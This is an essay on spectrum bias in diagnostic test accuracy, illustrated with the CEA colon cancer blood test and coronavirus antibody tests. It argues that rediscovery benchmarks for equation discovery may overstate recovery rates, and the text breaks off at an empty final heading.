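# Spectrum bias in diagnostic tests and the rediscovery of known scientific laws

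## What spectrum bias is and how it could affect rediscovery tests

Spectrum bias is an error in the estimated accuracy of a diagnostic test. It arises when the study participants differ from the patients doctors will test in how severe or obvious their disease is. A test can separate the very ill from the very well and still do badly on the patients doctors order tests for, whose condition is in doubt. Ransohoff and Feinstein described the problem in 1978, and medical researchers have since learned a good deal about when it occurs.

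Something like spectrum bias may affect equation discovery, the use of computers to find scientific laws in measurements. Researchers usually test a discovery method by giving it data that follow a textbook law and checking whether it finds the law. Textbook laws may be the clear cases of science. If they are, a method's score on them could overstate how well it will do on data that nobody yet understands.

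### How researchers score a diagnostic test

Researchers assess the accuracy of a diagnostic test, called the index test, by comparing its results with a reference standard, an independent procedure used to determine who has the disease. Barton, Ethier and colleagues (2017), in *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, give the example of the Neer test for a shoulder inflammation, with surgical observation as the reference standard. A reference standard can also be wrong, because it is only the best reasonable evidence of the disease.

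Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive on the index test. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. Positive predictive value is the probability that a person with a positive result has the disease, which is what the doctor and the patient want to know.

An invented example from Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, shows how the measures fit together. A family doctor is thinking of buying a test for bacterial infection, to use on patients with coughs, sore throats and the like. About 10% of such patients have a bacterial infection. A published study puts both the sensitivity and the specificity of the test at 97%. Among 1,000 patients the doctor should then expect these results:

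| | Bacterial infection | No bacterial infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 97 | 27 | 124 |
| Test negative | 3 | 873 | 876 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity comes from the left-hand column (97 of 100) and specificity from the middle one (873 of 900). The positive predictive value comes from the top row: 97 of the 124 positive results are correct, or 78%. In general, with prevalence p (the share of people who have the disease), sensitivity Se and specificity Sp,

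positive predictive value = p × Se / [p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)].

The 78% predictive value, which seems high enough to justify prescribing antibiotics, is based on a published study that compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from its orthopaedic clinic. A separate study tried the same test on a cross-section of the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. With these figures, the doctor should expect 72 correct positives and 72 false ones per 1,000 patients, which gives a predictive value of 50%.

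Both calculations use the same prevalence, 10%. The error is in the sensitivity and specificity, which textbooks have often treated as fixed properties of a test. Doctors learn early on that predictive value depends on prevalence and that they must adjust for it, but that adjustment does not correct this error.

### Why accuracy depends on the mix of cases

Blood glucose varies continuously from person to person, and doctors diagnose diabetes when the fasting level reaches 7.0 millimoles per litre. Every glucose measurement has some error, so the wrong results fall mostly on people near the cut-off. Suppose the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5. A person whose true level is 7.1 will get a reading below 7.0, and so a false all-clear, about 42% of the time. For a person whose true level is 9.0, the chance is about three in 100,000.

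A test's sensitivity therefore varies with how clear the cases are. The figure in a published study is an average weighted by the case mix, which is the proportion of clear, moderate and unclear cases among the ill people the researchers enrolled. For example, a test might catch 99% of clear cases, 85% of moderate ones and 60% of unclear ones. If 80% of the ill participants in a study are clear cases, 15% moderate and 5% unclear, the test's sensitivity is 95%. If the proportions are 20%, 30% and 50%, the same test's sensitivity is 75%.

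Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated the effect. They gave each simulated person a true value for some trait and a measured value that contained error, and counted a true value of 7 or more as disease. In one population, the true values followed a single bell curve, so many people were close to the cut-off. In another, the true values formed two humps, and most people were well above or below the cut-off. Disease prevalence was 20% in both. In the first population, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, which meant 70 wrong results per 1,000 people. In the second, it had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%, which meant 12 wrong results per 1,000.

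Researchers create a roughly two-humped population when they use a case-control design, in which they recruit known cases and known non-cases separately, for example cases from a hospital and controls from the community. The design is convenient, but the people recruited tend to be those whose diagnosis was in little doubt. Newman and Kohn (2020), in *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, call the extremes the "sickest of the sick" and the "wellest of the well". Very sick cases inflate only sensitivity, and very healthy controls inflate only specificity.

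Specificity depends on what the people without the disease have instead, which is easy to overlook. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) gives the example of a blood test for acute heart failure in emergency patients who are short of breath. Of the 842 controls (patients without acute heart failure), 72 had a chronically weak heart and were breathless for some other reason, such as bronchitis. Their levels of the hormone that the test measures averaged 346 picograms per millilitre, against 110 in the other controls, and the cut-off was 100. With these 72 patients included, the specificity was 76%. Leaving them out would have raised it by a modest six points, to about 82%, even though they were fewer than a tenth of the controls.

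Researchers can also exclude unclear cases after enrolment by setting aside results that are hard to read. Kohn and colleagues compare studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. In two studies with 146 patients in total, sensitivity was 100% and specificity was 95%, but the researchers enrolled patients when it was convenient and may have left out ambiguous scans. In another study, the researchers enrolled 183 consecutive patients and required the operator to call each scan positive or negative. Sensitivity was 70% and specificity was 89%. Excluding ambiguous scans could explain the gap, though three small studies cannot establish this.

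Accuracy does not always fall when a test moves from the study to the clinic. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, pooled 6,909 accuracy studies, leaving out case-control designs, and found that sensitivity tended to be higher and specificity lower where the disease was more common. The simulated single-humped population behaves in the same way. When the whole curve shifts upward, more people have the disease and more of them lie well above the cut-off, while the remaining healthy people are clustered just below it. But Vijfschagt et al. (2025), in *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across healthcare settings*, compared 13 tests between patients a doctor had referred to specialist care and patients without a referral, and found no universal pattern. Among three blood and similar markers,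 the difference in sensitivity ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 21. A change in case mix is therefore a reason to expect a different accuracy, but predicting the direction requires knowing which cases a study has too many of.

### Spectrum effect and spectrum bias

Some researchers dislike the word "bias" here. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect", as did Mulherin and Miller in their 2002 article *Spectrum Bias or Spectrum Effect?* Their objection is reasonable. If a test catches 98% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones, both figures are correct, and the difference between them is a fact about the test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that an estimate from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group. The mistake is to apply the figure for severe cases to mild ones. It seems best to keep both terms, "effect" for the real variation between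 subgroups and "bias" for the error of applying a figure to a different mix of cases.

Goehring, Perrier and Morabia (2003), in *Spectrum bias*, use "bias" more strictly, only for cases where the likelihood ratio changes. For a positive result, this ratio is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), and it is the factor by which the result multiplies the odds that the patient has the disease. Sensitivity and specificity often change in opposite directions, so their effects on the ratio can cancel. A test with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity in one group, and 90% and 92.5% in another, has a likelihood ratio of 12 in both, so a positive result is equally strong evidence in either group. Goehring and colleagues applied their measure to 15 examples from the literature and concluded that spectrum effects are more common than spectrum bias in this strict sense.

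For the cervical smear test, the changes in sensitivity and specificity did not cancel out. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, reanalysed data on 1,781 French women, some attending for routine screening and others referred to a clinic after an abnormal smear. Sensitivity was 70% and specificity 94% in screening, compared with 93% and 60% in the referral clinics, and the likelihood ratio of a positive smear fell from about 12 to a little over 2. Differences between the two groups of women did not explain all of this fall. The pathologists knew each woman's clinical history, and may well have been more likely to call a smear abnormal if a previous one had been. When two pathologists read the same slides without that knowledge and settled their disagreements afterwards, specificity in the referral clinics rose to 77%,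 and Elie and Coste no longer found that the setting changed the likelihood ratios once they allowed for other factors. An apparent effect of case mix can therefore come partly from what the examiners already knew, which will also matter for equation discovery.

### Symbolic regression and the rediscovery test

Most work on equation discovery uses symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a table of numbers. In ordinary regression, the analyst chooses the form of the formula, such as a straight line, and the computer adjusts only the constants. In symbolic regression, the computer also searches for the form by combining variables, constants and operations such as addition, multiplication, logarithms and sines. Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*, trace the idea back to early rule-based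 programs such as BACON. Many current programs, including the widely used PySR, apply genetic programming, which alters and recombines a population of formulas and keeps those that do well. Programs often penalise long formulas too, because a long enough formula can fit anything, including noise.

Equation discovery is attractive compared with other kinds of curve-fitting because a correct law continues to hold outside the range of the data. Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *ERBench*, a benchmark for equation discovery, with Newton's law of cooling, which describes how a warm object approaches the temperature of its surroundings. They fitted a polynomial to the first 35 minutes of cooling. It matched those minutes closely but predicted that the object would later become colder than the room. The equation that PySR found from the early minutes gave much more sensible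 predictions for later times.

This is also why predictive accuracy is an unsatisfactory way to score a discovery method. Two formulas can agree on all the available data even though only one of them is the law. Many researchers therefore use a rediscovery test, in which the method succeeds if it returns a known law. The score is the recovery rate, the share of problems on which the method returns the true equation, constants aside. *On the post-hoc Evaluation of PDE Discovery* (2026), a review of work on finding differential equations from data, reports that most papers in that area try to recover a known equation as a proof of concept rather than discover a new theory.

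Kahlmeyer and colleagues explicitly treat rediscovery as a forecast, not just a proof of concept. They argue that an algorithm that reliably rediscovers known laws is a credible tool for finding new ones. This is a natural inference, and the same kind of inference as expecting the 97% from the hospital study to hold in the family doctor's practice. Whether it is sound depends on whether the known laws, and the data from which the method recovered them, resemble the problems on which scientists will use it.

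### A proposed correspondence

Laid side by side, the terms match up as follows.

| Diagnostic testing | Equation discovery |
|---|---|
| Patient | One dataset |
| Disease | A compact law behind the data |
| Severity | How plainly the law shows in the data |
| Healthy person, or one with a different illness | Data with no simple law behind them |
| Index test | The discovery method |
| Reference standard | The textbook equation |
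| Sensitivity | Recovery rate |
| Specificity | Share of datasets without a simple law for which the method returns none |
| Positive predictive value | Probability that a returned equation is the true law |

The row for severity has an exact treatment. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) asked how much noise a dataset can contain before nobody can identify the formula that produced it. They took a known formula, computed its value at 100 random points and added random error, making 40 such datasets at each level of noise. A program then searched for rival formulas that described the data more economically, counting both the length of the formula and how badly it fit. If such a rival exists, no method can identify the true law from the data alone.

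For one of their formulas, the true law beat every rival on every dataset as long as the noise was low. Once the standard deviation of the noise passed about 0.6, rivals began to win on some of the datasets, and above 2 they won on virtually all. At higher noise still, the winners were mostly trivial formulas, such as a constant. There are thus clear cases, cases that go one way or the other by luck, and hopeless cases. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues also derived an approximate upper limit on the noise at which the true law remains identifiable:

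s ≈ √( V × N / [2D + (k − 1) × ln N] )

Here V is the variance of the law's output over the range of the data, N is the number of data points, and k is the number of constants in the law. D measures how much more complex the law is than a trivial formula. The noise limit is higher when the output varies more or there are more data points, and lower when the law is longer. Quadrupling the number of points roughly doubles the limit. The real limit can be lower, because the derivation compares the law with only one trivial formula, and another formula may beat the true law at a lower noise level.

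Even the range of x can turn a clear case into an unclear one. Kahlmeyer and colleagues point out that with slightly noisy data and large values of x, one cannot tell x² from x² + log x. The logarithm adds 17% to x² at x = 2, but only about 0.05% at x = 100. A benchmark designer who samples x between 1 and 3 therefore makes the same law much easier to identify than one who samples it between 50 and 100, just as a study that recruits sicker patients makes their disease easier to detect.

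The correspondence is looser elsewhere. A diagnostic test gives a yes-or-no result, whereas a discovery method has to pick the right law from very many candidates, so it can fail on a lawful dataset by returning a wrong equation as well as by returning nothing. The rows for specificity and predictive value are a larger difficulty, because a recovery rate is defined only for datasets that have a law to recover and so can measure only the counterpart of sensitivity. Yet Bartlett and colleagues warn that noisy or scanty data can lead to spurious equations, and that highly complex systems with many interacting variables may have no simple equation.

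Suppose a method recovers 80% of the laws it is tested on, but also returns a plausible-looking formula for 30% of datasets that have no simple law. If one new dataset in ten has a compact law behind it, only 23% of the equations the method returns will be true laws. These three input figures are invented, but a user who knows only the recovery rate can't tell whether the share of true laws is 23% or 95%. The strict definition of spectrum bias, which is based on likelihood ratios, can't be applied to a recovery rate alone either, because a likelihood ratio also depends on how often the method returns a formula when there is no law. The broader definition, which covers any figure measured on one mix of cases and applied to another, can still be used.

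### The hypothesis, and what would count against it

Rediscovery tests may contain too many clear cases, which would make recovery rates higher on these tests than the same methods would achieve on problems from current research.

There are decent grounds for suspecting spectrum bias in rediscovery tests. When researchers generate test data from a textbook formula, they know in advance that a compact law exists and which variables belong in it, and they choose the range and the noise. Scientists with a new dataset have none of these assurances. Bartlett and colleagues expect the best opportunities for symbolic regression to lie in areas such as galaxy formation, superconductivity and the behaviour of materials, where many parts interact and nobody can easily derive the large-scale law from the small-scale one. These may not be the same kind of problem as rediscovering Newton's law of cooling.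 Kahlmeyer and colleagues also report that recovery gets harder with increasing complexity for every known symbolic regression algorithm, so a test set of short formulas will make all of them look better than they would on longer ones.

Famous laws are not always easy cases, though. Scientists discovered some of them from noisy, imperfect measurements, and the developer of PySR built a set of test problems, EmpiricalBench, from such laws. A rediscovery test on data like that might be no easier than real use. Benchmark designers can also vary the difficulty on purpose, as Kahlmeyer and colleagues do by changing the sample size, range and distribution of the data. The medical evidence on referred and non-referred patients is another reason not to assume the direction of a bias before measuring it.

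A separate problem can produce the same symptom. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes that the target of a rediscovery test may already have occurred in a system's training data or in the design of the benchmark. A language model trained on physics textbooks can return a famous equation without inferring anything from the numbers. This is closer to the case of the pathologist who knew the patient's history than to that of an easy patient. It also needs a different remedy, since noisier data would do little to stop a model from recalling the equation. When a system scores lower on unfamiliar problems, researchers therefore need to check whether those problems were harder or merely new.

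No paper on equation discovery appears to have used the term "spectrum bias", so applying it here is conjecture. Machine learning has a related concept called evaluation bias. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) defines it as bias that occurs when the data in a benchmark do not represent the target population, and cites collections of face images in which only 7.4% and 4.4% of the pictures showed darker-skinned women. A program could fail badly on those pictures and still get a high overall score. Spectrum bias is a more specific idea because it involves ordering cases by how clear they are, so someone who knows which cases are missing can predict the direction of the error.

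That makes the hypothesis testable. If it is right, a method's recovery rate should fall when researchers keep the laws the same but make the data less favourable, with more noise, a less revealing range of values, or extra measured variables that play no part in the law. The rate should fall again on problems taken from current research, by an amount that the change in difficulty can account for. If a method's recovery rate stayed level through such changes, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. Failures are informative even if the hypothesis is true. Kohn and colleagues argue that when a medical study's flaws favour a test and the test still does poorly, one can believe the poor result. Similarly, a discovery method that cannot recover a short textbook law from clean data is unlikely to do better on a galaxy survey.

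## The colon cancer blood test that prompted the idea

Ransohoff and Feinstein wanted to know why so many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after promising early results. One of their two examples was a blood test for cancer of the colon and rectum. It looked nearly perfect in 1969, but within three years other hospitals found that it missed many cancers and gave positive results in people who had none.

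### A nearly perfect result

The test measures carcinoembryonic antigen, or CEA, a protein on the surface of certain cells. Phil Gold and Samuel Freedman discovered it in Montreal in the 1960s. *The Carcinoembryonic Antigen (CEA)*, a review by Gold and Goldenberg written some three decades later, describes the experiment. Gold and Freedman injected rabbits with an extract of tumour from a patient's colon, then removed from the rabbits' serum the antibodies that also bound to healthy tissue from the same colon. The remaining antibodies bound to something in the tumour that the researchers could not find in the healthy tissue. The same substance turned up in other cancers of the digestive tract and in the fetal gut during the first two trimesters, hence the name. Gold (1980) recalled a "somewhat naive hope" that immunology would supply a marker both specific and sensitive.

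Tumours release some of the antigen into the blood. In 1969 Thomson, working with Gold and Freedman, published a radioimmunoassay for it, a technique that measures tiny amounts of a substance by letting it compete with a radioactively labelled version for a limited supply of antibody. LeBel, Deodhar and Brown summarise the results in *Evaluation of a radioimmunoassay for carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system*. The study covered 200 cases, and the assay could detect as little as 2.5 nanograms per millilitre. It found the antigen in 35 of 36 patients with colorectal cancer, but not in healthy people or in patients with diseases of other organ systems, cancerous or not. When surgeons removed the whole tumour, the antigen disappeared from the blood.

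The test detected cancer in 35 of 36 patients, a sensitivity of 97%. With so few patients, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 86% to nearly 100%, but even 86% would be very good for a blood test. However, the patients had established cancers. Gold and Goldenberg write that, despite warnings, word soon spread that "the definitive test for bowel cancer was at hand". In London, a team at the Royal Marsden Hospital and the Chester Beatty Research Institute began clinical testing in 1971 and set up a computer database to prepare for screening the population. Laurence (1982) recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* that the team's results showed screening would be of very limited benefit.

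### Early cancers and inflamed bowels

LeBel and colleagues, at the Cleveland Clinic, first tried the assay with Gold's main reagents and without changing the method. Technical problems made 40% of their samples unusable. In the rest, the test detected only 65% of colorectal cancers, and it was positive in 70% of patients whose bowel was inflamed through the full thickness of its wall. They then improved the procedure, obtained a better antiserum and ran a double-blind study of 154 cases, with these results among others:

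| Patients | Positive | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer | 46 of 56 | 82% |
| Other digestive cancers | 14 of 15 | 93% |
| Inflammation through the full bowel wall | 14 of 18 | 78% |
| Chronic inflammation of the bowel lining | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| Diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the colon) | 8 of 12 | 67% |
| Healthy people | 2 of 14 | 14% |

The specificity calculated from this table depends almost entirely on who counts as a control. It is 86% if the controls are the healthy people, but 26% if they are the 38 patients who had inflamed bowels but no cancer. The second figure matters more because doctors usually order a test for bowel cancer when a patient has bowel symptoms.

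The assay could explain part of the difference from 1969. LeBel and colleagues counted anything above 1 nanogram per millilitre as positive, and a low cut-off produces more false positives. But they had already seen many false positives when they followed Gold's method unchanged. They also had Gold's own laboratory in Montreal test 21 samples independently. Seven came from patients with inflamed bowels or lupus and no known cancer, and all seven tested positive. Unless the Montreal assay had changed a good deal since 1969, few of the original controls can have resembled these patients.

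The Cleveland patients were not typical either. Moore and colleagues had tested 41 patients with colitis and found only one positive, who turned out at surgery to have cancer. LeBel and colleagues thought severity of illness might explain the difference, because their patients were extremely ill and needed surgery, whereas most of Moore's were outpatients. If so, the 26% also reflects case mix, which this time made the test look worse, and the specificity in an ordinary clinic would be somewhere between the two groups' figures.

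Diseases outside the bowel also caused false positives. According to Gold and Goldenberg, more than 90% of people with chronic liver disease and half of those with acute liver disease have raised levels of the antigen or similar substances. Levels also tend to be higher in smokers and older people. LeBel and colleagues found positive results in patients with chronic lung disease, kidney failure and diabetes. They had only two patients with each, too few for a percentage, but they pointed out that these illnesses are common at the same ages as cancer.

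The test's sensitivity fell just as badly in people with early-stage cancer. Doctors grade colorectal cancer by how far it has spread, from Dukes stage A, the earliest, to stage D, when it has reached distant organs. Gold and Goldenberg cite a study by Holyoke and colleagues in which antigen levels were raised in 18% of patients with stage A cancer, 53% at B1, 62% at B2, 65% at C1 and 79% at C2. The test therefore missed about four in five stage A cancers, which are the ones a screening programme is meant to find.

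Even stage A patients in such a study already have a diagnosis. *Evaluation of serum CEA, CYFRA21-1 and CA125 for the early detection* (2015) comes closer to screening because it used stored blood that people had given before they were diagnosed with colorectal cancer. In samples from the last year before diagnosis, with the usual cut-off of 5 nanograms per millilitre, sensitivity was 25% and specificity was 95%. Halving the cut-off raised sensitivity to 57.5% but lowered specificity to 81%.

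Suppose a health service screens 10,000 people, of whom 50 (an invented figure) have a cancer that would otherwise be diagnosed within a year. At the usual cut-off, the test would flag 12 or 13 of them, along with about 500 people who have no cancer, so roughly one positive result in 40 would be correct. Going by the 1969 figures, it would find 48 or 49 of the 50 and raise few or no false alarms.

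### The two faults that Ransohoff and Feinstein identified

In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) reviewed a series of investigations and traced the misleading results to two faults. One was too narrow a spectrum of diseased patients, non-diseased patients or both. The other was a failure to keep the reading of the test independent of the final diagnosis. They concluded that avoiding these faults might have prevented both the early optimism about the antigen test and the later disillusionment.

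Too narrow a spectrum of people with the disease inflates a test's sensitivity, which exaggerates its power to rule the disease out. Too narrow a spectrum of people without the disease inflates its specificity, which exaggerates its power to rule the disease in. The antigen test had both problems.

Patients with cancer can be unrepresentative in their symptoms and other illnesses as well as in the extent of the tumour. Gold and Goldenberg note that antigen levels tend to be higher in patients with symptoms, but these patients are also more likely to have advanced disease, so the effects of symptoms and stage are hard to separate. Other illnesses can affect both sensitivity and specificity. If a man with a small colon tumour also has cirrhosis, his liver disease may raise his antigen level, and the result is counted as a correct detection of the tumour. If he has cirrhosis but no tumour, the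 same reading is a false positive. A study that includes the first man and excludes the second will overestimate both sensitivity and specificity.

The lack of independence can work in either direction. When the person reading the test knows the diagnosis, borderline results tend to be read as positive in the sick and negative in the healthy, which inflates both sensitivity and specificity. The antigen assay produces a number, so it leaves less room for this bias than a smear or a scan, but someone still has to choose the cut-off and decide which odd readings to repeat.

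Knowledge of the test result can also influence the diagnosis. Gold and Goldenberg report that in 1979 more than half of the physicians in one study thought a raised level in a non-smoker without symptoms should prompt an aggressive search for colon cancer. For example, a test might flag 50 of 100 people who have cancer. If doctors search thoroughly in those 50, they may find every tumour, but if they search less thoroughly in the 50 with negative results, they may find only 25. The test would then appear to have detected 50 of 75 cancers, or 67%, although it detected only 50 of 100. The 25 missed cancers would count as true negatives, which would also raise the measured specificity slightly.

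The French smear study by Elie and Coste shows that partial knowledge has a different effect. In the referral clinics, blind reading raised specificity but lowered sensitivity slightly, from 93% to 89%. Every woman there had a suspicious history, whether or not she currently had the disease, so knowing the history made pathologists more likely to read smears as abnormal in the sick and the healthy alike. In routine screening, sensitivity was lower when the context was known (70% against 75%) and specificity was slightly higher (94% against 92%). That fits the same explanation, although the gap in sensitivity amounts to only three or four women, and the blind reading also had the advantage of a second pathologist. Unblinded reading therefore inflates both sensitivity and specificity only when the reader's information separates the sick from the healthy. The diagnosis itself separates them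 perfectly, and a language model that can recall a textbook law is in much the same position as a reader who knows the diagnosis.

The other example in the 1978 paper was the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, which doctors hoped would distinguish bacterial infections from other causes of fever. Early optimism about this test also gave way to disillusionment. Certain white blood cells turn a pale yellow dye into dark blue grains, and do so more actively during many bacterial infections. A technician counts the blue cells by eye under a microscope, so the technician's expectations can influence the result more than they would in a radioimmunoassay.

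The faults persisted after they were identified. *Use of Tumor Markers in Gastrointestinal Cancers*, a pooled analysis, covered 151 studies of the antigen and two other markers and rated 40% of them at high risk of bias in how they selected patients. For colorectal cancer, the antigen had a pooled sensitivity of 53% and a pooled specificity of 86%. Researchers have since tried measuring the antigen in stool instead of blood. Every study of this approach reviewed in *Potential of Fecal Carcinoembryonic Antigen for Noninvasive Detection of Colorectal Cancer* used a case-control design.

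### What success on clear cases establishes

Clear cases are still worth testing on because they are easy to find and researchers can trust a poor result on them. Simple arithmetic shows how much less they learn from a good result.

Let c be the share of clear cases among the sick people a doctor will actually test, and s the test's sensitivity on clear cases. If the test misses every unclear case, its overall sensitivity is c × s. If it does as well on unclear cases as on clear ones, the figure is s. So, provided the test does no better on unclear cases than on clear ones,

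c × s ≤ sensitivity in use ≤ s.

If one case in five is clear, a test that catches 40% of clear cases will catch between 8% and 40% of all cases, so researchers can drop it without enrolling any unclear patients. A test that catches 97% of clear cases, as the antigen test did in 1969, will catch between 19% and 97% of all cases, so it could be excellent or useless. The same reasoning applies to a recovery rate. If a discovery method recovers 90% of textbook laws and one research problem in ten is as clear as a textbook law, we can be sure only that it will solve at least 9% of the research problems.

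The upper bound depends on the proviso, which can fail if "clear" merely means "severe". Gold and Goldenberg report that the antigen is raised in 95% of patients whose tumour cells still resemble normal tissue, but in as few as 30% of those whose tumour cells have mostly lost that resemblance. The latter tumours tend to be more aggressive, so a study of only those patients would have enrolled very sick people and still underestimated the test's sensitivity in everyone else. A case is clear when the signal the test relies on is strong, so a researcher has to find out what governs that signal before treating a poor result as final.

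The 1969 study did establish that well-developed colorectal cancers usually release measurable antigen into the blood, and that the antigen disappears when the tumour is removed. These two facts later became the basis for the test's main use, which is monitoring patients after surgery. Doctors measure a patient's antigen level repeatedly and treat a sustained rise as a sign that the cancer may have returned. In a study of over 300 patients that Gold and Goldenberg cite, two raised readings in a row detected recurrence with 84% sensitivity and 100% specificity, and in 72% of cases they came before any other sign.

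*Plasma CEA in the post-surgical monitoring of colorectal carcinoma* (Tate, 1982) reports a British study of 468 patients that kept the treating doctors unaware of the antigen levels, avoiding one of the faults identified in 1978. The level rose in 65% of patients whose cancer returned, and in over half of them it rose before doctors detected the recurrence by other means. A surprising number of patients had a single raised reading that later went back to normal, which is a good reason to wait for a second reading.

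According to *The use of carcinoembryonic antigen in the clinical management of patients* (1985), it took about 18 years to work out what the test was good for. The entry *Carcinoembryonic Antigen (CEA), Serum* in MercyOne Northeast Iowa's current laboratory catalogue recommends the test for monitoring colorectal and certain other cancers and warns that it is not useful for screening the general population.

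## Coronavirus antibody tests and the measured size of the bias

Changes to the assay may have caused part of the fall in the antigen test's sensitivity between Montreal and Cleveland, so nobody can say how much of it came from differences between the patients. A German team later measured the effect of patient differences alone, using blood tests for past coronavirus infection.

### How manufacturers validated the early tests

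In early 2020, health authorities wanted to know how many people had already caught the coronavirus, including those who had never felt ill. Antibodies in the blood can reveal a past infection, and manufacturers quickly produced tests for them. To measure sensitivity, they needed blood from people known to have had the virus. The obvious source was patients with a positive PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material in a swab. Most of these patients had symptoms, and some were in hospital. To measure specificity, manufacturers used blood stored since before the pandemic, which could not contain antibodies to the new virus.

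In *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) describe validating their own laboratory's test in this way. An evaluation of Roche's first test used 204 samples from 69 PCR-positive patients and 5,272 samples from before December 2019. *Information given by websites selling home self-sampling COVID-19 tests* reports that Abbott evaluated its test on 122 samples from 31 people with symptoms and a positive PCR test, and on 1,070 negative samples, 997 of them from before the outbreak. The headline figure was based on 88 of the positive samples, which came from at most 31 people. The test found antibodies in all 88, and one company selling it to the public described it as "proven to be 100% accurate".

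The manufacturers' studies were case-control studies that included hardly anyone with a mild infection. People who have had a mild infection tend to have fewer antibodies, and a survey of the general population will include many such people. The manufacturers had little choice, since in the spring of 2020 almost nobody had a collection of blood from people with mild infections.

### The same blood samples scored twice

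Einhauser and colleagues had better data. Researchers had already invited a random sample of 6,608 residents of Tirschenreuth, a German county with a severe first wave, and had complete results from three antibody tests for 4,185 of them. Of these, 432 were positive on at least one test. Einhauser and colleagues selected the 430 who had given enough blood for further work and 426 people of similar age and sex who were negative on all three tests, for a total of 856. They then weighted the results to represent all 4,185 participants.

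Their reference standard was virus neutralisation, the ability of a person's blood serum to stop the virus from infecting cells. For safety, they used a different virus that carried the coronavirus's spike protein. They diluted each serum step by step and estimated the dilution at which it still blocked half of the infections. They counted a serum as positive if that dilution was 20-fold or more.

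Einhauser and colleagues compared several tests with this standard, including their in-house test, one from the Chinese company YHLO, and two from Roche. Roche N detects antibodies to a protein inside the virus, and the newer Roche S detects antibodies to the spike protein on its surface. They imitated a manufacturer's validation by removing the 241 people whose neutralisation values were above 1 but below 100. This left 615 people whose blood neutralised the virus either strongly or hardly at all. Einhauser and colleagues chose these limits in advance and ran the comparison only once, to avoid searching for a dramatic example.

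| Test | Sensitivity stated by the maker | Clear-cut samples only | All samples | Gain from removing unclear samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YHLO | 97.3% | 95.9% | 85.3% | 11 points |
| In-house | 96% | 98.2% | 89.2% | 9 points |
| Roche N | 98.8% | 100% | 93.9% | 6 points |
| Roche S | 99.5% | 99.5% | 97.2% | 2 points |

The paper's text gives the gains for YHLO and Roche N as nearly 10 and approximately 7 points, but its table of results supports the figures here. The confidence intervals for the two sensitivities do not overlap for the first three tests, but they do for Roche S, so its gain could be due to chance.

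The comparison isolates the effect of case mix because each person's result on a given test came from the same blood sample, machine and cut-off in both rounds of scoring. The laboratory staff did not know the results of the other tests, so those results could not have influenced their readings. Anyone could run the same comparison on a benchmark for equation discovery by scoring a method on every problem, then again without the hard ones.

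The published percentages imply that about two in five of the positive samples were weak, with neutralisation values between 20 and 100. On that assumption, the YHLO test detected roughly 70% of the weak positives and 96% of the strong ones, while Roche N detected roughly 85% and 100%. If three-fifths of cases are clear, strong positives and YHLO detects 96% of them, the bounds in the previous section put its overall sensitivity between 58% and 96%. The actual figure was 85%, in the upper part of that range, because the test detected most of the weak cases too.

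The gains are probably somewhat larger than the effect of case mix alone, because neutralisation is also measured with error. A sample with a true value of 18 might come out at 22. If an antibody test then called that sample negative, the result would count as a miss even though the error was in the reference standard. Removing everyone with a value between 1 and 100 removes these mistakes too. A narrower excluded band would probably have produced smaller gains.

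Specificity rose by less than 0.3 percentage points for all four tests, since it was already about 99% or higher and could not rise much. Nothing in Tirschenreuth seems to have caused large numbers of false positives the way inflamed bowels did for the antigen test. The YHLO test's specificity was 99.4% in the population sample, higher than its maker's figure of 96.3%.

Einhauser and colleagues note that the tests licensed earliest gained the most from removing unclear samples, and suggest that later manufacturers had a more varied supply of samples. This is plausible, but four tests are too few to establish it, and the pattern depends on how one measures the gain. With the unclear samples removed, the share of positives that YHLO missed fell from 14.7% to 4.1%, a reduction of 72%. For Roche S, a newer test, it fell from 2.8% to 0.5%, a reduction of more than 80%. Roche S missed fewer positives,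 but at least as large a proportion of its misses were on unclear samples. A very good test can therefore have a small bias in percentage points because it makes few errors.

A different kind of study, of a British finger-prick test called the AbC-19, provides a check. An early evaluation put the test's sensitivity at 97.7% and its specificity at 100%. In November 2020, Mulchandani and colleagues published a larger study of English key workers, which the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating the accuracy of the AbC-19TM Rapid Test* discusses. They estimated the specificity at 97.9%. They estimated the sensitivity at 92.5% in people with an earlier positive PCR test and 84.7% in other workers in whom a laboratory test had found antibodies. Using that laboratory test as the reference standard for both groups gave sensitivities of 94.2% and 84.7%. This gap of nearly 10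 percentage points is close to the gains for YHLO and the in-house test.

Kevin McConway, a statistician quoted by the Science Media Centre, thought the early evaluation had perhaps included too few borderline samples. The AbC-19 shows its result as a coloured line, and the trained staff who read the devices sometimes disagreed about whether a line was there, mostly in samples with few antibodies. At a prevalence of 10%, about one positive result in five would be wrong, whereas the early evaluation's specificity of 100% implied that none would be.

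### The diagnostic odds ratio

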